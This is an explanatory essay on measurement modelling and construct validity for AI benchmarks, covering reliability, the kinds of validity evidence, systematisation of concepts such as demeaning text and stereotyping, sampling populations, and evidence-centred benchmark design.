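# Measurement modelling for AI benchmarks: building them and documenting their limitations

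## What does it mean for a benchmark to measure something?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for scoring a model's responses to them. Researchers usually publish a model's result as a single number, which other people use to compare models or to judge how fast the field is progressing.

Suppose the items are 1,000 school mathematics problems and a language model gets 870 of them right. The narrow reading of its 87% score is that the model gave the accepted answer to that many of these problems, on this run, under these instructions. The broad reading is that the model is good at mathematical reasoning. Most people want the broad reading, since the answers to the problems were already known. But nobody can observe reasoning ability directly, and the broad reading can be false even when the narrow one is true. For example, the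 training data may have included the same problems, or the model may fail if someone rewords them.

Mathematical reasoning is the *construct* here, the abstract property that the benchmark is meant to measure. An *indicator* is an observable variable taken as a sign of the construct, such as whether the final answer is correct. *Operationalisation* means turning a definition of the construct into items, instructions, scoring rules and a way of combining the results. A *measurement model* is an explicit account, often a statistical one, of how the construct connects to the observed data. Anyone who treats a score as evidence of more than performance on the test items relies on assumptions about that connection, usually without having written them down. Measurement modelling means writing those assumptions down and testing them.

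### Two simple measurement models

The practice comes from the social sciences, and two computer scientists, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, did much to bring it into computing. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, begin with height, which looks like something one just reads off a ruler. Even so, someone has to decide whether hair and shoes count, and whether standing height is the right quantity for a person who uses a wheelchair. After that comes error: the ruler tilts, its marks are coarse, the person holding it misreads. The *n*th measurement of a person's height is then

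$$\hat{h}_n = h + \varepsilon_n$$

where $h$ is the true height and $\varepsilon_n$ is the error in that particular measurement. This is a measurement error model. It usually comes with a further assumption, that the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a small variance $\sigma^2$. If that holds, the errors cancel as measurements pile up, and their average converges on $h$.

The errors are different when the heights come from people's own entries on dating sites. Toma and colleagues, in a study that Jacobs and Wallach cite, found that men and women both overstate their height there, men more often and by more. The equation still holds, because any number is the truth plus some error, but the assumption about the errors does not. Their mean is above zero and depends on gender. Collecting more entries will not help, because the average will still be too high. A benchmark has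 the same problem if its scoring rule rejects correct answers in an unexpected format and some models use that format more than others. Adding 10,000 items would make the wrong ranking look more precise without correcting it.

Socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, is harder to measure because no instrument measures it directly. Even a researcher who simply uses income relies on two models. One links status $s$ to income $i$, here by assuming $s = i$. The other links true income to recorded income $\hat{i}$, here by assuming $\hat{i} = i$. The researcher needs both assumptions to write $s = \hat{i}$ and treat recorded income as a person's status.

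The first half can fail for an artist with a lot of wealth but a low income, whose status is higher than their income suggests. The second half failed in Britain's Universal Credit benefits system, which added up a claimant's wages over a one-month window whose start depended on the date of the claim. If a claimant received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in one window, and the system would then calculate the benefit from a monthly income of £2,000. The formula $s = i$ is also only one of many possible choices. Jacobs and Wallach offer $i = 4 \times s^2$ as another, and we cannot tell from income data alone which is right.

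The broad reading of the 87% has this form because it equates reasoning ability with accuracy on the items, and accuracy with the recorded score.

Stand-ins of this kind can cause harm. Some US healthcare providers use models that predict future costs to choose patients for extra care, assuming that patients with greater needs will have higher costs. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach discuss, examined one such model and found that Black and white patients with comparable predicted costs differed in health. Only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. People with poor access to care have lower costs however ill they are, so predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed the problem.

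### Reliability, validity and the evidence for them

*Reliability* is how consistent a measurement is when repeated under the same conditions. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of a score, though scholars still dispute this definition. *Construct validity* is the part of validity concerned with whether a benchmark measures the construct its authors say it measures, and it matters most for the broad reading.

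The textbook chapter *Scale reliability and validity* gives the example of a weighing scale that always shows ten pounds too little, which makes it perfectly reliable but not valid. *Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies this distinction to language models by separating two kinds of error. Random error fluctuates between measurements and averages out over many of them; it lowers reliability, and statisticians summarise it as a standard error. Systematic error lowers validity and persists however often the test is repeated. If the model with 87% scores 86% and 88% on two further runs, that is evidence of reliability, but it doesn't show whether the problems require reasoning.

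Unreliable scores are less common than reliable ones that measure the wrong thing, but they are more obviously useless. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, whom a statistical model of "teacher effectiveness" gave 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability does not change that much in a year. A score therefore has to be reliable to mean anything, but reliability alone is not enough.

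Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of validity evidence. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same seven to generative AI. Its running example is an evaluation of how much a chatbot's output demeans social groups. The indicators are counts of linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal.

- *Face validity*: the method and the scores look plausible to someone who inspects them. A colleague reading the list of linguistic patterns might notice that it leaves out common slurs. This is a subjective check, and passing it proves little.
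- *Content validity*: the items cover the whole of the construct and nothing else. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto the EU AI Act's taxonomy of model capabilities. Hallucination took up 61.6% of the relevant coverage. Evading human oversight and self-replication got none, so a high average over those questions could not support a claim about loss of control.
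- *Convergent validity*: the scores agree with other measures of the same construct. If two raters score machine-written summaries for coherence, their ratings should correlate strongly. The comparison needs a measure that someone has already validated, since two benchmarks with the same flaw will also agree.
- *Discriminant validity*: the scores do not track constructs from which they should differ. Wallach and colleagues point to mathematical-reasoning scores that correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.
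- *Predictive validity*: the scores predict something outside the benchmark that ought to go with the construct. A coding benchmark would have it if models with higher scores produced fewer faults in software that people actually use. Good performance on held-out items from the same benchmark is a different matter, because those items share all of its assumptions.
- *Hypothesis validity*: the scores bear out what people already know about the construct. If demeaning text is a common cause of user complaints, outputs with high scores should turn up often among the complaints. The border with predictive validity is blurred, and some traditions merge the two.
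- *Consequential validity*: the effects of using the scores are acceptable. A company might use the demeaning-text measure to suppress outputs, and so block text that members of those same groups had requested for writing about their own lives.

None of these has a pass mark. Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree, and Wallach and colleagues add that evidence from one context does not carry over to another without being checked again. They would also ask for more evidence where the stakes are higher.

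### Should the items agree with one another?

Convergent evidence rests on the expectation that signs of the same construct go together. For some constructs that expectation is a mistake.

Psychologists usually treat general intelligence as a cause of its indicators, such as scores on tests of reasoning, knowledge and memory. A person with more of it does better on all of these tests, so the scores correlate. Blotenberg, Schang and Boywitt (2022), in *Should indicators be correlated?*, contrast this with the Apgar score, a quick assessment of a newborn. The examiner gives 0, 1 or 2 each for heart rate, breathing effort, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, then adds up the points. The total summarises five features that matter, and it is useful whether or not they correlate.

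Methodologists call the first kind of model *reflective* and the second *formative*. Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, write the reflective model as

$$y_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

and the formative one as

$$\eta = \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \dots + \gamma_i x_i + \zeta$$

In both equations, $\eta$ is the construct. In the reflective equation, the construct causes the indicators, where $\lambda_i$ is the strength of its effect on indicator $y_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error in that indicator. In the formative equation, the construct results from the indicators. Each indicator $x_i$ contributes with a weight $\gamma_i$, and $\zeta$ covers whatever the chosen indicators leave out. Socioeconomic status is a standard formative case, since a pay rise improves a person's status without changing their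 education.

A benchmark developer who picks the wrong measurement model will draw the wrong conclusion from the data. If "reasoning" names a single ability, then items that barely correlate are evidence that the benchmark measures several things, or very little. "Safety" may instead be a combination of refusing to help with weapons, keeping personal data private and not insulting users. An AI model can do well at one of these and badly at another even if the benchmark is sound. Test developers often drop items that correlate poorly with the rest, which here would remove part of the construct. Blotenberg and colleagues describe a quality-of-life questionnaire for asthma in which selecting items by statistical criteria alone would have excluded several that mattered a great deal to patients. Such low correlations are common. In a nursing home study reported in *Where should Momma go?*, the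 indicator for falls had an average correlation of 0.06 with 24 other indicators of quality.

A formative score needs good coverage and defensible weights. Simply adding the components is also a choice of weights, and it lets a high mark on one component offset a low mark on another. The Apgar score shows how much the right components and weights depend on what the score is used for. *Assessing the postnatal condition*, an analysis of 2,093 newborns, found that heart rate, muscle tone, reflexes and breathing all correlated moderately with how much resuscitation the babies received at five minutes (0.44 to 0.52), but skin colour did not. The total score has also failed to predict specific neurological outcomes in babies born at term, though *The Apgar Score and Infant Mortality* notes that it was not designed to.

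VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, argues that real data will often violate both the reflective and the formative model, because the causally relevant phenomena behind a psychological or social construct generally have several dimensions. Some methodologists would give up formative measurement because they think such constructs lack a stable meaning, while *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* defends them as summaries for particular purposes. Benchmark authors should therefore say which kind of construct they have in mind before anyone interprets a correlation.

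### From psychological tests to benchmarks

In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a test developer should investigate before publishing a test. For some tests this was easy, because an employer who gives applicants a block-manipulation test cares only whether it predicts something about their work. But many tests were supposed to measure traits for which no adequate standard of comparison existed, and for these the committee introduced the term "construct validity". *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains the reasoning with a hypothetical test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to show how well the test predicts sweating. Anyone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety must also rule out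 other interpretations, such as that it measures academic ambition. The paper then imagines that the test correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness, and close to zero with social class or career aims. The near-zero correlations count against the ambition interpretation. No single result is enough to establish that the test measures anxiety, so the claim has to be judged on the whole pattern of findings.

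Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, stressed that a test can also correlate too highly with tests of something else. Their example was a test of "social intelligence" from the 1930s. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, and with subtests of ordinary mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48, which left little reason to think social intelligence was separate from mental alertness. They also warned that tests can agree because they share a format. They defined reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with a continuum in between. Agreement between two multiple-choice benchmarks on how models rank is therefore weaker evidence of validity than agreement between a multiple-choice benchmark and a set of practical tasks. Samuel Messick,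 an educational measurement theorist, later argued that validity is a property of the interpretation of a score, not of the test, and that it includes the consequences of using the score.

Political scientists had a related problem with words like "democracy", because people disagree about both the idea and the data. In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) insisted on separating disputes about concepts from disputes about measurement, and described four levels, from a broad concept down to individual scores. Jacobs and Wallach applied the same distinction to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Several papers then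 proved that no such tool can meet both standards when the groups' reoffending rates differ. Jacobs and Wallach concluded that the two sides held different ideas of fairness, and that the mathematics had obscured a disagreement about values.

These methods were developed for people, so applying them to AI systems takes some care. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people", and *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) cautions that a construct such as emotional intelligence may need a different definition, or matter more or less, for an AI system.

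Also in 2021, Raji, Bender and colleagues examined the construct validity of two of the best-known benchmarks of the time, ImageNet and GLUE, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a children's book about a museum whose rooms supposedly hold everything in the world. ImageNet is a huge collection of labelled photographs, which its creators described as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States, about 1% from China and 1.2% from India. GLUE and its successor, SuperGLUE, are suites of English-language tasks for testing "general" language understanding. GLUE's creators collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. The eight or nine tasks that remained did not cover pragmatics (how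 context shapes meaning) and had no proper treatment of negation. Yet in January 2021 Microsoft called its model's better-than-human SuperGLUE score "an important milestone toward general AI".

Raji and colleagues accept that such benchmarks are useful for well-defined tasks. But two case studies are weak evidence for their stronger thesis, that no dataset can measure a general capability. Cronbach and Meehl write that content validity is ordinarily established by defining the full universe of relevant items and sampling from it systematically, which neither benchmark's developers had done. A benchmark built this way would have a better claim to breadth than GLUE had. Its developers would first have to decide what belongs in the universe, though, and for "language understanding" or "reasoning" that means choosing one definition among many.

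## How is a vague concept made precise enough to measure?

Wallach and colleagues set out a procedure for choosing such a definition and turning it into a measurement. They adapted it from Adcock and Collier's work on concepts like democracy, and it has four levels:

- The *background concept* is the broad range of meanings that people attach to a term such as "reasoning".
- The *systematised concept* is the explicit definition that researchers choose from that range, stated in terms of things they can observe.
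- The *measurement instruments* are the procedures and materials that produce the measurements, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules.
- The *measurements* are the resulting scores or labels.

*Systematisation* moves from the first level to the second, *operationalisation* moves from the definition to the instruments, and *application* uses those instruments on data. The fourth process, *interrogation*, is the search for evidence that the instruments and the measurements are valid, and it can send researchers back to any earlier level. Practical limits can also send them back, since someone will probably simplify a definition that would take a year of annotation to apply.

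Wallach and colleagues object that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments, so nobody can say exactly what the instruments measure.

### Measuring demeaning text

In the example of a chatbot that may demean social groups, the background concept covers every social group and every view of what counts as demeaning, so the researchers start by narrowing it. They might limit the groups to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They might also adopt an existing definition, under which text is demeaning if it has "dehumanizing or offensive associations" or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity.

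That is still too loose, because two people can accept it and still disagree about whether a joke about forgetful pensioners threatens anyone's dignity. The researchers therefore turn to social psychology, sociolinguistics and anthropology, where scholars often define demeaning text by particular linguistic patterns. Such text may equate a group with an animal, an inanimate object or a disease, advocate treating the group like animals, or attribute the qualities of an object to it.

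These patterns come from a taxonomy by Emily Corvi and colleagues, *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025). Speech act theory is the study of what people do by saying something, such as asserting, urging or threatening. Corvi and colleagues went through the philosopher John Searle's classes of speech act for each type of harm and found patterns that the literature on hate speech and stereotyping would not have supplied by itself. For instance, calling a group animals is an assertion, while urging others to treat its members as animals is a directive, so the two need separate entries.

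The last part of systematisation is to say how the indicators, the counts of these patterns, combine. Here they simply add up:

$$D(o) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} c_j(o)$$

where $c_j(o)$ is the number of occurrences of pattern $j$ in output $o$, and $J$ is the number of patterns. An output that twice compares women to animals and once compares older people to a disease scores 3. For a set of outputs, the researchers add up the scores of all of them.

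This is a formative score with equal weights, so a passing comparison to an object counts as much as a call to treat people like animals. The total also grows with the amount of text, so a wordy chatbot could score worse than a terse one that is nastier per sentence. Both consequences follow from the definition, so anyone who objects to them can challenge the definition before annotation begins.

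Operationalisation starts with choosing who will do the counting. Sociolinguists are good at spotting linguistic patterns, and members of the three groups know from experience what demeans them. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, are probably cheapest but may need more training. The annotators need guidelines that name the groups and define every pattern, with examples, counterexamples and notes on how context changes its appearance. The researchers then train the annotators and run pilot studies to find where the guidelines are ambiguous. They also need a procedure for adding up the counts.

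After building the instruments, the researchers apply them to a sample of the chatbot's outputs and examine the results. They use the seven kinds of validity evidence from the previous section to judge whether the measure is valid, and some of these also help them locate the fault if it isn't.

| Evidence | A check on the demeaning-text measure | What a bad result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Face | A colleague looks over the patterns and the procedure | Missing slurs point to the definition; ignoring annotators' expertise when combining their counts points to the instruments |
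| Content | Group members review the patterns, and outside auditors review the instruments | The definition may lack a pattern, such as calling disabled people "inspirational"; a bug may drop one count from the sum |
| Convergent | Compare the counts with those of a classifier trained to find the same patterns | A fault in the instruments, because both measures share a definition |
| Discriminant | Compare the scores with measures of hostile text or negative sentiment | Near-identical scores suggest that the measure picks up general nastiness; completely unrelated scores are suspicious too |
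| Predictive | Use the scores to predict which user inputs mentioned the groups | A fault at either level |
| Hypothesis | See whether outputs with high scores draw more complaints | A fault at either level |
| Consequential | Look at the effects on annotators and on social groups | Annotators may burn out, and groups outside the definition may get less attention |

A second instrument built on the same definition can help show whether a fault lies in the definition or in the first instrument. If a classifier's scores correlate with user complaints but human annotators' scores don't, the annotation is probably at fault. If neither set of scores correlates with complaints, the definition is more likely to be at fault, though the assumption that they should correlate could also be wrong.

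### Who gets to argue about what

A disabled user who says that "inspirational" belongs on the list is disputing the definition, which needs a different fix from a bug that an engineer finds in the sum. If the definition appears only in code and annotation guidelines, the user may never find out that there was a choice to object to.

Wallach and colleagues say a concept's definition should be debated separately from its implementation, mainly because policymakers, users and members of marginalised groups can argue about a written definition without knowing how a classifier works. Few people outside machine learning can engage with the measurement instruments, so the debate about implementation is harder to open to them, though they can still help as annotators or auditors.

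Researchers can still disagree about the definition after separating the debates. Adcock, looking back on the original framework, still holds that researchers should justify their definition by the goals and context of their research rather than claim it is the correct one, and accept that others with different goals will choose differently. A company that wants to filter its chatbot's outputs and a regulator that wants to compare companies could reasonably pick different social groups. Adcock also reports an objection from political scientists who study how people interpret their own lives, that researchers who write the definition privilege the meanings that matter to them and ignore those that matter to the people concerned.

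An obvious response is to involve those people, but Wallach and colleagues do not explain how. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, tried this for the "cultural appropriateness" of AI-generated images. They held hour-long online workshops with blind and low-vision people in the UK and with current and former residents of two Indian states, Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Participants helped to write scoring rubrics for six objects, including the guide cane, the white and gold Kasavu saree and the mridangam, a drum used in South Indian classical music. The researchers then explored whether an AI model could apply the rubrics to new images, and reported several limitations of such automated judges. They sensibly treated participants as experts on their own experience, not as representatives of everyone who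 shares their identity, so other members of the same communities could still dispute the rubrics. In related work, *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026) asked stakeholders to check and refine an existing definition of erasure.

Even a careful written definition can be incomplete. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) points out that Corvi and colleagues define an "erasing illocutionary act", roughly an utterance that disempowers groups by treating them as more alike than they are, but do not appear to define erasure itself. Its authors could see what was missing, but they had to guess that erasure means the presence of such an act.

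### Amounts, instances and populations

The demeaning-text score also depends on which outputs the annotators read, and the original four levels don't cover this. Social scientists often start with a fixed set of data, such as a list of countries, but a chatbot can produce endless outputs, so someone has to decide which ones to score.

Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks*, deal with this by writing every measurement task in one form: measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]. They fill it in for a capability and for a risk:

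| | Mathematics tutor | Search chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Average | Prevalence |
| Concept | Performance | Stereotyping |
| Instances | Standardised test questions | The system's outputs |
| Population | The Korean CSAT mathematics exam | The current US deployment |

All four entries need a definition and a way to apply it. For the search chatbot, an instance could be an answer alone or an answer together with the user's query. If the answer is "Yes, usually", an annotator who cannot see the query cannot tell whether it is a stereotype. The amount also needs both a definition and a way to estimate it, because the quantity of interest (the true share of stereotyping answers) differs from the estimate that researchers compute from a sample.

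In the tutoring example, the evaluation is supposed to be about mathematical reasoning, but the template's entry for the concept is "performance". Someone can fill in the template without justifying the step from one to the other.

The population can change the result more than anything else. Wallach and colleagues contrast typical use of a chatbot with adversarial use, in which people try to provoke bad outputs. Typical use is the right population for measuring whether an ordinary user is more likely to see demeaning text or stereotypes. A developer building a filter may learn more from adversarial use. Conclusions about one population are unreliable when the sample comes from the other. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that estimates of everyday stereotyping based on red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures, are likely to be far too high.

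A made-up case shows how far off they can be. Suppose that queries about social groups make up 2% of a search chatbot's real traffic but half of the test set. The chatbot stereotypes in 10% of its answers to those queries and in 0.1% of its other answers. The rate in any mixture of queries is

$$p = \sum_k w_k p_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of queries of type $k$ and $p_k$ is the rate of stereotyping in answers to them. On the test set this gives $0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 0.1\% = 5.05\%$. In real use it gives $0.02 \times 10\% + 0.98 \times 0.1\% \approx 0.3\%$, about a seventeenth as much. Reweighting the two types would correct the estimate, but the developer has to know the real shares.

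Both numbers are correct, but for different populations. The definition should therefore include the population and the sampling plan, because "the rate of stereotyping" has no single value without them.

Unreleased systems are harder to evaluate because they have no real traffic to sample. Queries from another product are an imperfect substitute, because what a user types next depends on the system's last answer. Some researchers simulate users instead, but they have to show that the simulated users behave like real ones.

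Chouldechova and colleagues admit that their template specifies what to do but not how. It also gives no help in deciding which measurement is worth making or how to use the result.

### What happens without a definition

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models. StereoSet has 16,995 instances built from 321 target terms, according to the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), and covers gender, race, profession and religion. Both benchmarks define stereotypes in general terms. Wallach and colleagues object that neither definition connects stereotyping to anything observable, so the crowdworkers who helped build the benchmarks had to rely on their own ideas. They may have disagreed, for example, about whether a true generalisation about a group can be a stereotype.

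The basic item is a pair of sentences that differ in a few words, one of them supposedly a stereotype. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability. The ideal is 50%, on the reasoning that an unbiased model has no overall preference. StereoSet also includes meaningless options, to check that the model can distinguish them from meaningful ones.

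Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined these two benchmarks, along with WinoBias and Winogender, as measurement models of stereotyping. They asked whether the sentence pairs express a clear and consistent construct, whether the pairs capture that construct, and whether it makes sense to combine them into a score the way the benchmarks do. Their conference presentation lists four pitfalls under the first question, five under the second and six under the third.

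One faulty pair describes a civil servant as either a "bureaucrat" or a "bee keeper" at heart. It is unclear which social group the first version harms, or why a model should assign the two versions equal probability. In another pair, Vince was either "poor" or "rich" "and so he had very little money". Only "poor" fits the rest of that sentence, so a model's preference for it is not evidence of stereotyping.

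The scoring rule also has problems. It records only which sentence in a pair a model prefers, even when a good model should find both improbable, as when the two versions call the majority of Black people and the majority of white people "crazy and violent". A model can reach the ideal score of 50% while preferring the stereotype in half of all pairs. Blodgett and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks may not offer meaningful measurements.

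The developers of *BanStereoSet* (2024), a stereotype dataset in Bangla, corrected five of these pitfalls by hand and counted the sentences affected in their final dataset:

| Pitfall | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Unrelated groups or attributes | 58 |
| Harmless or irrelevant stereotype | 47 |
| Awkward, unnatural text | 35 |
| Options that do not represent a stereotype and its opposite | 15 |
| Stereotype of a broad group applied to a narrower one | 9 |

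These counts come from the Bangla dataset, so they do not give an error rate for StereoSet, but they suggest that badly matched comparisons are a bigger problem than clumsy writing.

*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) presented its benchmark as more reliable than StereoSet because crowdworkers who checked samples validated 80% of its examples and only 62% of StereoSet's. That difference in quality is real, but it does not replace a definition of stereotyping. If the people who write and check the items share a vague idea of stereotyping, they can agree with one another and still be measuring something other than stereotyping.

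Systematisation would probably have prevented the fault in the bureaucrat pair, since any definition that required harm to a social group would have excluded it. The spelling mistakes and the sentence about Vince are ordinary failures of quality control, which could occur even in a benchmark with an excellent definition. The audit is therefore good evidence that someone needs to check items carefully, but somewhat weaker evidence for the full four-level procedure.

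Capability benchmarks can have the same gap. Wallach and colleagues point out that MATH and FrontierMath, both used to test mathematical reasoning, start from different ideas of it. MATH is about "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath is about "AI's potential contributions to mathematical research". Research also involves deciding which problems are worth solving, but a benchmark's creators have already chosen the problems. Someone who treats both scores as measures of "mathematical reasoning" will tend to attribute a difference between them to difficulty, when the benchmarks may be measuring different things.

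Benchmarks in this area also differ in their indicators. Some count correct final answers, while others check whether each step is correct or redundant. Wallach and colleagues credit the developers with some light systematisation, but the definition is usually incomplete, and the developers mix it up with practical decisions such as where to get the problems.

### Is it worth the trouble?

Wallach and colleagues answer several objections they have heard in conversation. One is that current evaluations are flawed but "kind of work", and that everyone already uses them. They reply that this is no longer good enough because people now use AI systems in so many real settings, and that a common procedure would make it easier to see when two measurements are comparable.

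This reply would fail if the choice of definition made little difference to the results. There is some evidence that it makes a large one. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, compared three definitions each of hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. A language model wrote one after a single prompt, a group of AI agents wrote another after a simulated expert discussion, and the researchers translated the third from published work. They labelled the same texts under each definition and tested how well one set of labels predicted another. For a label $g$ in the target definition, the measure was

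$$R_g = 1 - \frac{CE_g}{H_g}$$

where $H_g$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $CE_g$ is the prediction error that remains once the other definition's labels are known. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on knowing how common the label is. The averages ran from 0.35 to 0.51 for hate-based rhetoric and from 0.12 to 0.32 for digital empathy. Some of the gap for empathy reflects format, since the published version used rating scales and the others used categories. Even so, two teams could both report on "empathy" and be sorting the same conversations quite differently.

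So the first reply holds for broad claims about contested constructs. It is less convincing for a developer who only wants to know whether yesterday's change broke the model's arithmetic, because the narrow reading of a score is enough for that.

Wallach and colleagues rightly argue that validating a measure against labelled data, which other researchers say they already do, covers only one narrow sense of validity. The labels are measurements too, and if annotators produced them without a definition of the concept, agreement with the labels leaves the concept just as vague. The 80% validation rate for CrowS-Pairs is an example of this problem.

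Another objection is that evaluating AI is not social science. Wallach and colleagues reply that people use these systems for subjective, human tasks, so many of the relevant concepts are bound up with society. That works for demeaning text but less obviously for mathematics. A better answer is that a concept needs a definition because it is vague, whether or not it is social. In another of their examples, a model's tendency to regurgitate its training data, the quantity looks purely technical, but someone has to decide whether 30 tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) are enough to count or whether it takes 50, and whether a translation is a near-verbatim copy. Those decisions matter in disputes over privacy and copyright. Wallach and colleagues also say that they are not proposing to give AI systems tests designed for humans.

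They are least persuasive about the time, effort and money the framework takes. They tell people without the time or budget to consult social scientists that the framework does not require it, though it is probably a good idea when the stakes are high. They tell people who already think about their assumptions that the process "shouldn't be a heavy lift". But Agarwal and colleagues, a team that includes Wallach, call systematisation "cognitively demanding and resource-intensive" and say that this is part of why people skip it. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) also notes that there is little guidance on what a systematised concept should contain, how detailed it should be or whom to involve.

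Agarwal and colleagues hoped that AI could reduce the effort by drafting definitions for people to revise. Their results were mixed. Two experts, both co-authors of the paper, each spent about 15 hours assessing the definitions of one concept. The simpler AI draft for digital empathy scored 4 out of 5 for clarity, against 2 for the version translated from published work. All three definitions of hate-based rhetoric scored 1. The AI drafts were often inconsistent. One defined its target groups by a list of protected characteristics, then left some of them out of the categories that annotators would use. The study did not test whether better definitions lead to better annotations, or whether AI help makes the process easier for practitioners. Without that evidence, a developer with a small budget cannot tell how much systematisation is worthwhile.

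## How do test items, instructions and scoring become evidence about a capability?

After defining a construct, a developer still has to write items, decide what instructions to give the models and work out how to score the answers. A mistake in any of these steps can stop the score from measuring the construct. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure for making and recording these choices, called Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design. It treats benchmarking as gathering evidence about whether, or how far, a model has some capability, the paper's term for a construct. For instance, if a language model spots the mistake in "their going to the mall", that is evidence that it knows some grammar.

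### From school tests to benchmarks

The procedure comes from evidence-centred design, which Robert Mislevy and other educational researchers developed for testing students. *A Brief Introduction to Evidence-Centered Design* (Mislevy, Almond and Lukas, 2003) illustrates it with the Graduate Record Examinations, a test for applicants to graduate school. The main idea is that a test is an argument from evidence to a claim about the student (*Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, 2026). Designers have to set out every part of the argument before they write items or collect data.

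Suppose a school wants to know which pupils need remedial reading classes. Under evidence-centred design, the test designer starts from that decision and works backwards to the skill that matters, then to tasks that would reveal it. A designer who starts by writing questions will tend to write ones that are easy to mark, and then look for a reason why a total below 12 means that a pupil needs help.

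*Implications of Evidence Centered Design for Educational Testing* (2006) lists the Educational Testing Service and Cisco Systems among the organisations that had adopted the approach. More recently, *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026) used it to develop a test for introductory physics courses.

The full method has five layers, from studying the subject to delivering the test. Liu and colleagues borrow mainly from one of them, the conceptual assessment framework, which consists of several "models". Mislevy and Riconscente, in *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design*, sum up the student model as "What Are We Measuring?" and the evidence model as "How Do We Measure It?". Liu and colleagues call their versions "modules" because "model" already has another meaning in AI.

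| School test | Benchmark | What the designer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Student model | Capability module | Which constructs to measure and how to define them |
| Task model | Content module | The pool of available items |
| Presentation model | Adaptation module | How to instruct or prepare whoever takes the test |
| Assembly model | Assembly module | Which items from the pool to use, and how many |
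| Evidence model | Evidence module | How to score each response and combine the scores |

### Starting from the decision

Before working on any of the modules, the designer states the benchmark's intended use: what kind of system it is for, who will read the results, and how those people should interpret and act on them. Liu and colleagues warn that without this statement, designers will make choices out of convenience or habit, and others may apply the benchmark to systems it does not suit.

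Even people in one profession can want different things from an evaluation. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) reports a day-long discussion with 23 journalism practitioners about how to evaluate AI for newsrooms. Some wanted a standard benchmark for the whole industry, while others wanted guidance on testing models for their own tasks. A leaderboard would suit the first group but do little for the second, however good its items were. The practitioners rarely chose models by their benchmark scores and mostly judged the output by feel.

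The intended use of a test affects every later step. In an invented example, a town council wants a language model on its website to answer residents' questions about parking permits. The model will receive the relevant policy document with each question and should answer from that document without adding facts. The council's digital team will compare five models and use the results to decide which, if any, can answer residents without a member of staff checking each reply.

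For each module, the designer has to *describe* each choice, *justify* it by explaining why it should produce the right evidence, and *support* that explanation, which is a hypothesis, with theory or data. For example, the council might describe its items as questions about permits and justify them on the grounds that residents ask such questions. It could support this by comparing the items with last year's emails from residents.

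### What to measure, and with which questions

Systematisation belongs in the capability module, along with an explanation of why the construct matters for the intended use. The council calls an answer faithful if every factual statement in it appears in the document or follows from it. Even a true fact from elsewhere counts as an addition, because permit rules change every year and what a model learned in training may be out of date.

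Under that definition alone, a model that refuses every question would get full marks. The council therefore needs a second construct, answering the question when the document contains the answer. To support both choices, it could ask the staff who handle parking complaints whether made-up rules and unhelpful refusals both cause problems. The designer should also consider whether the models could have the capability, since a model that can take in only ten pages cannot take in a whole 40-page policy.

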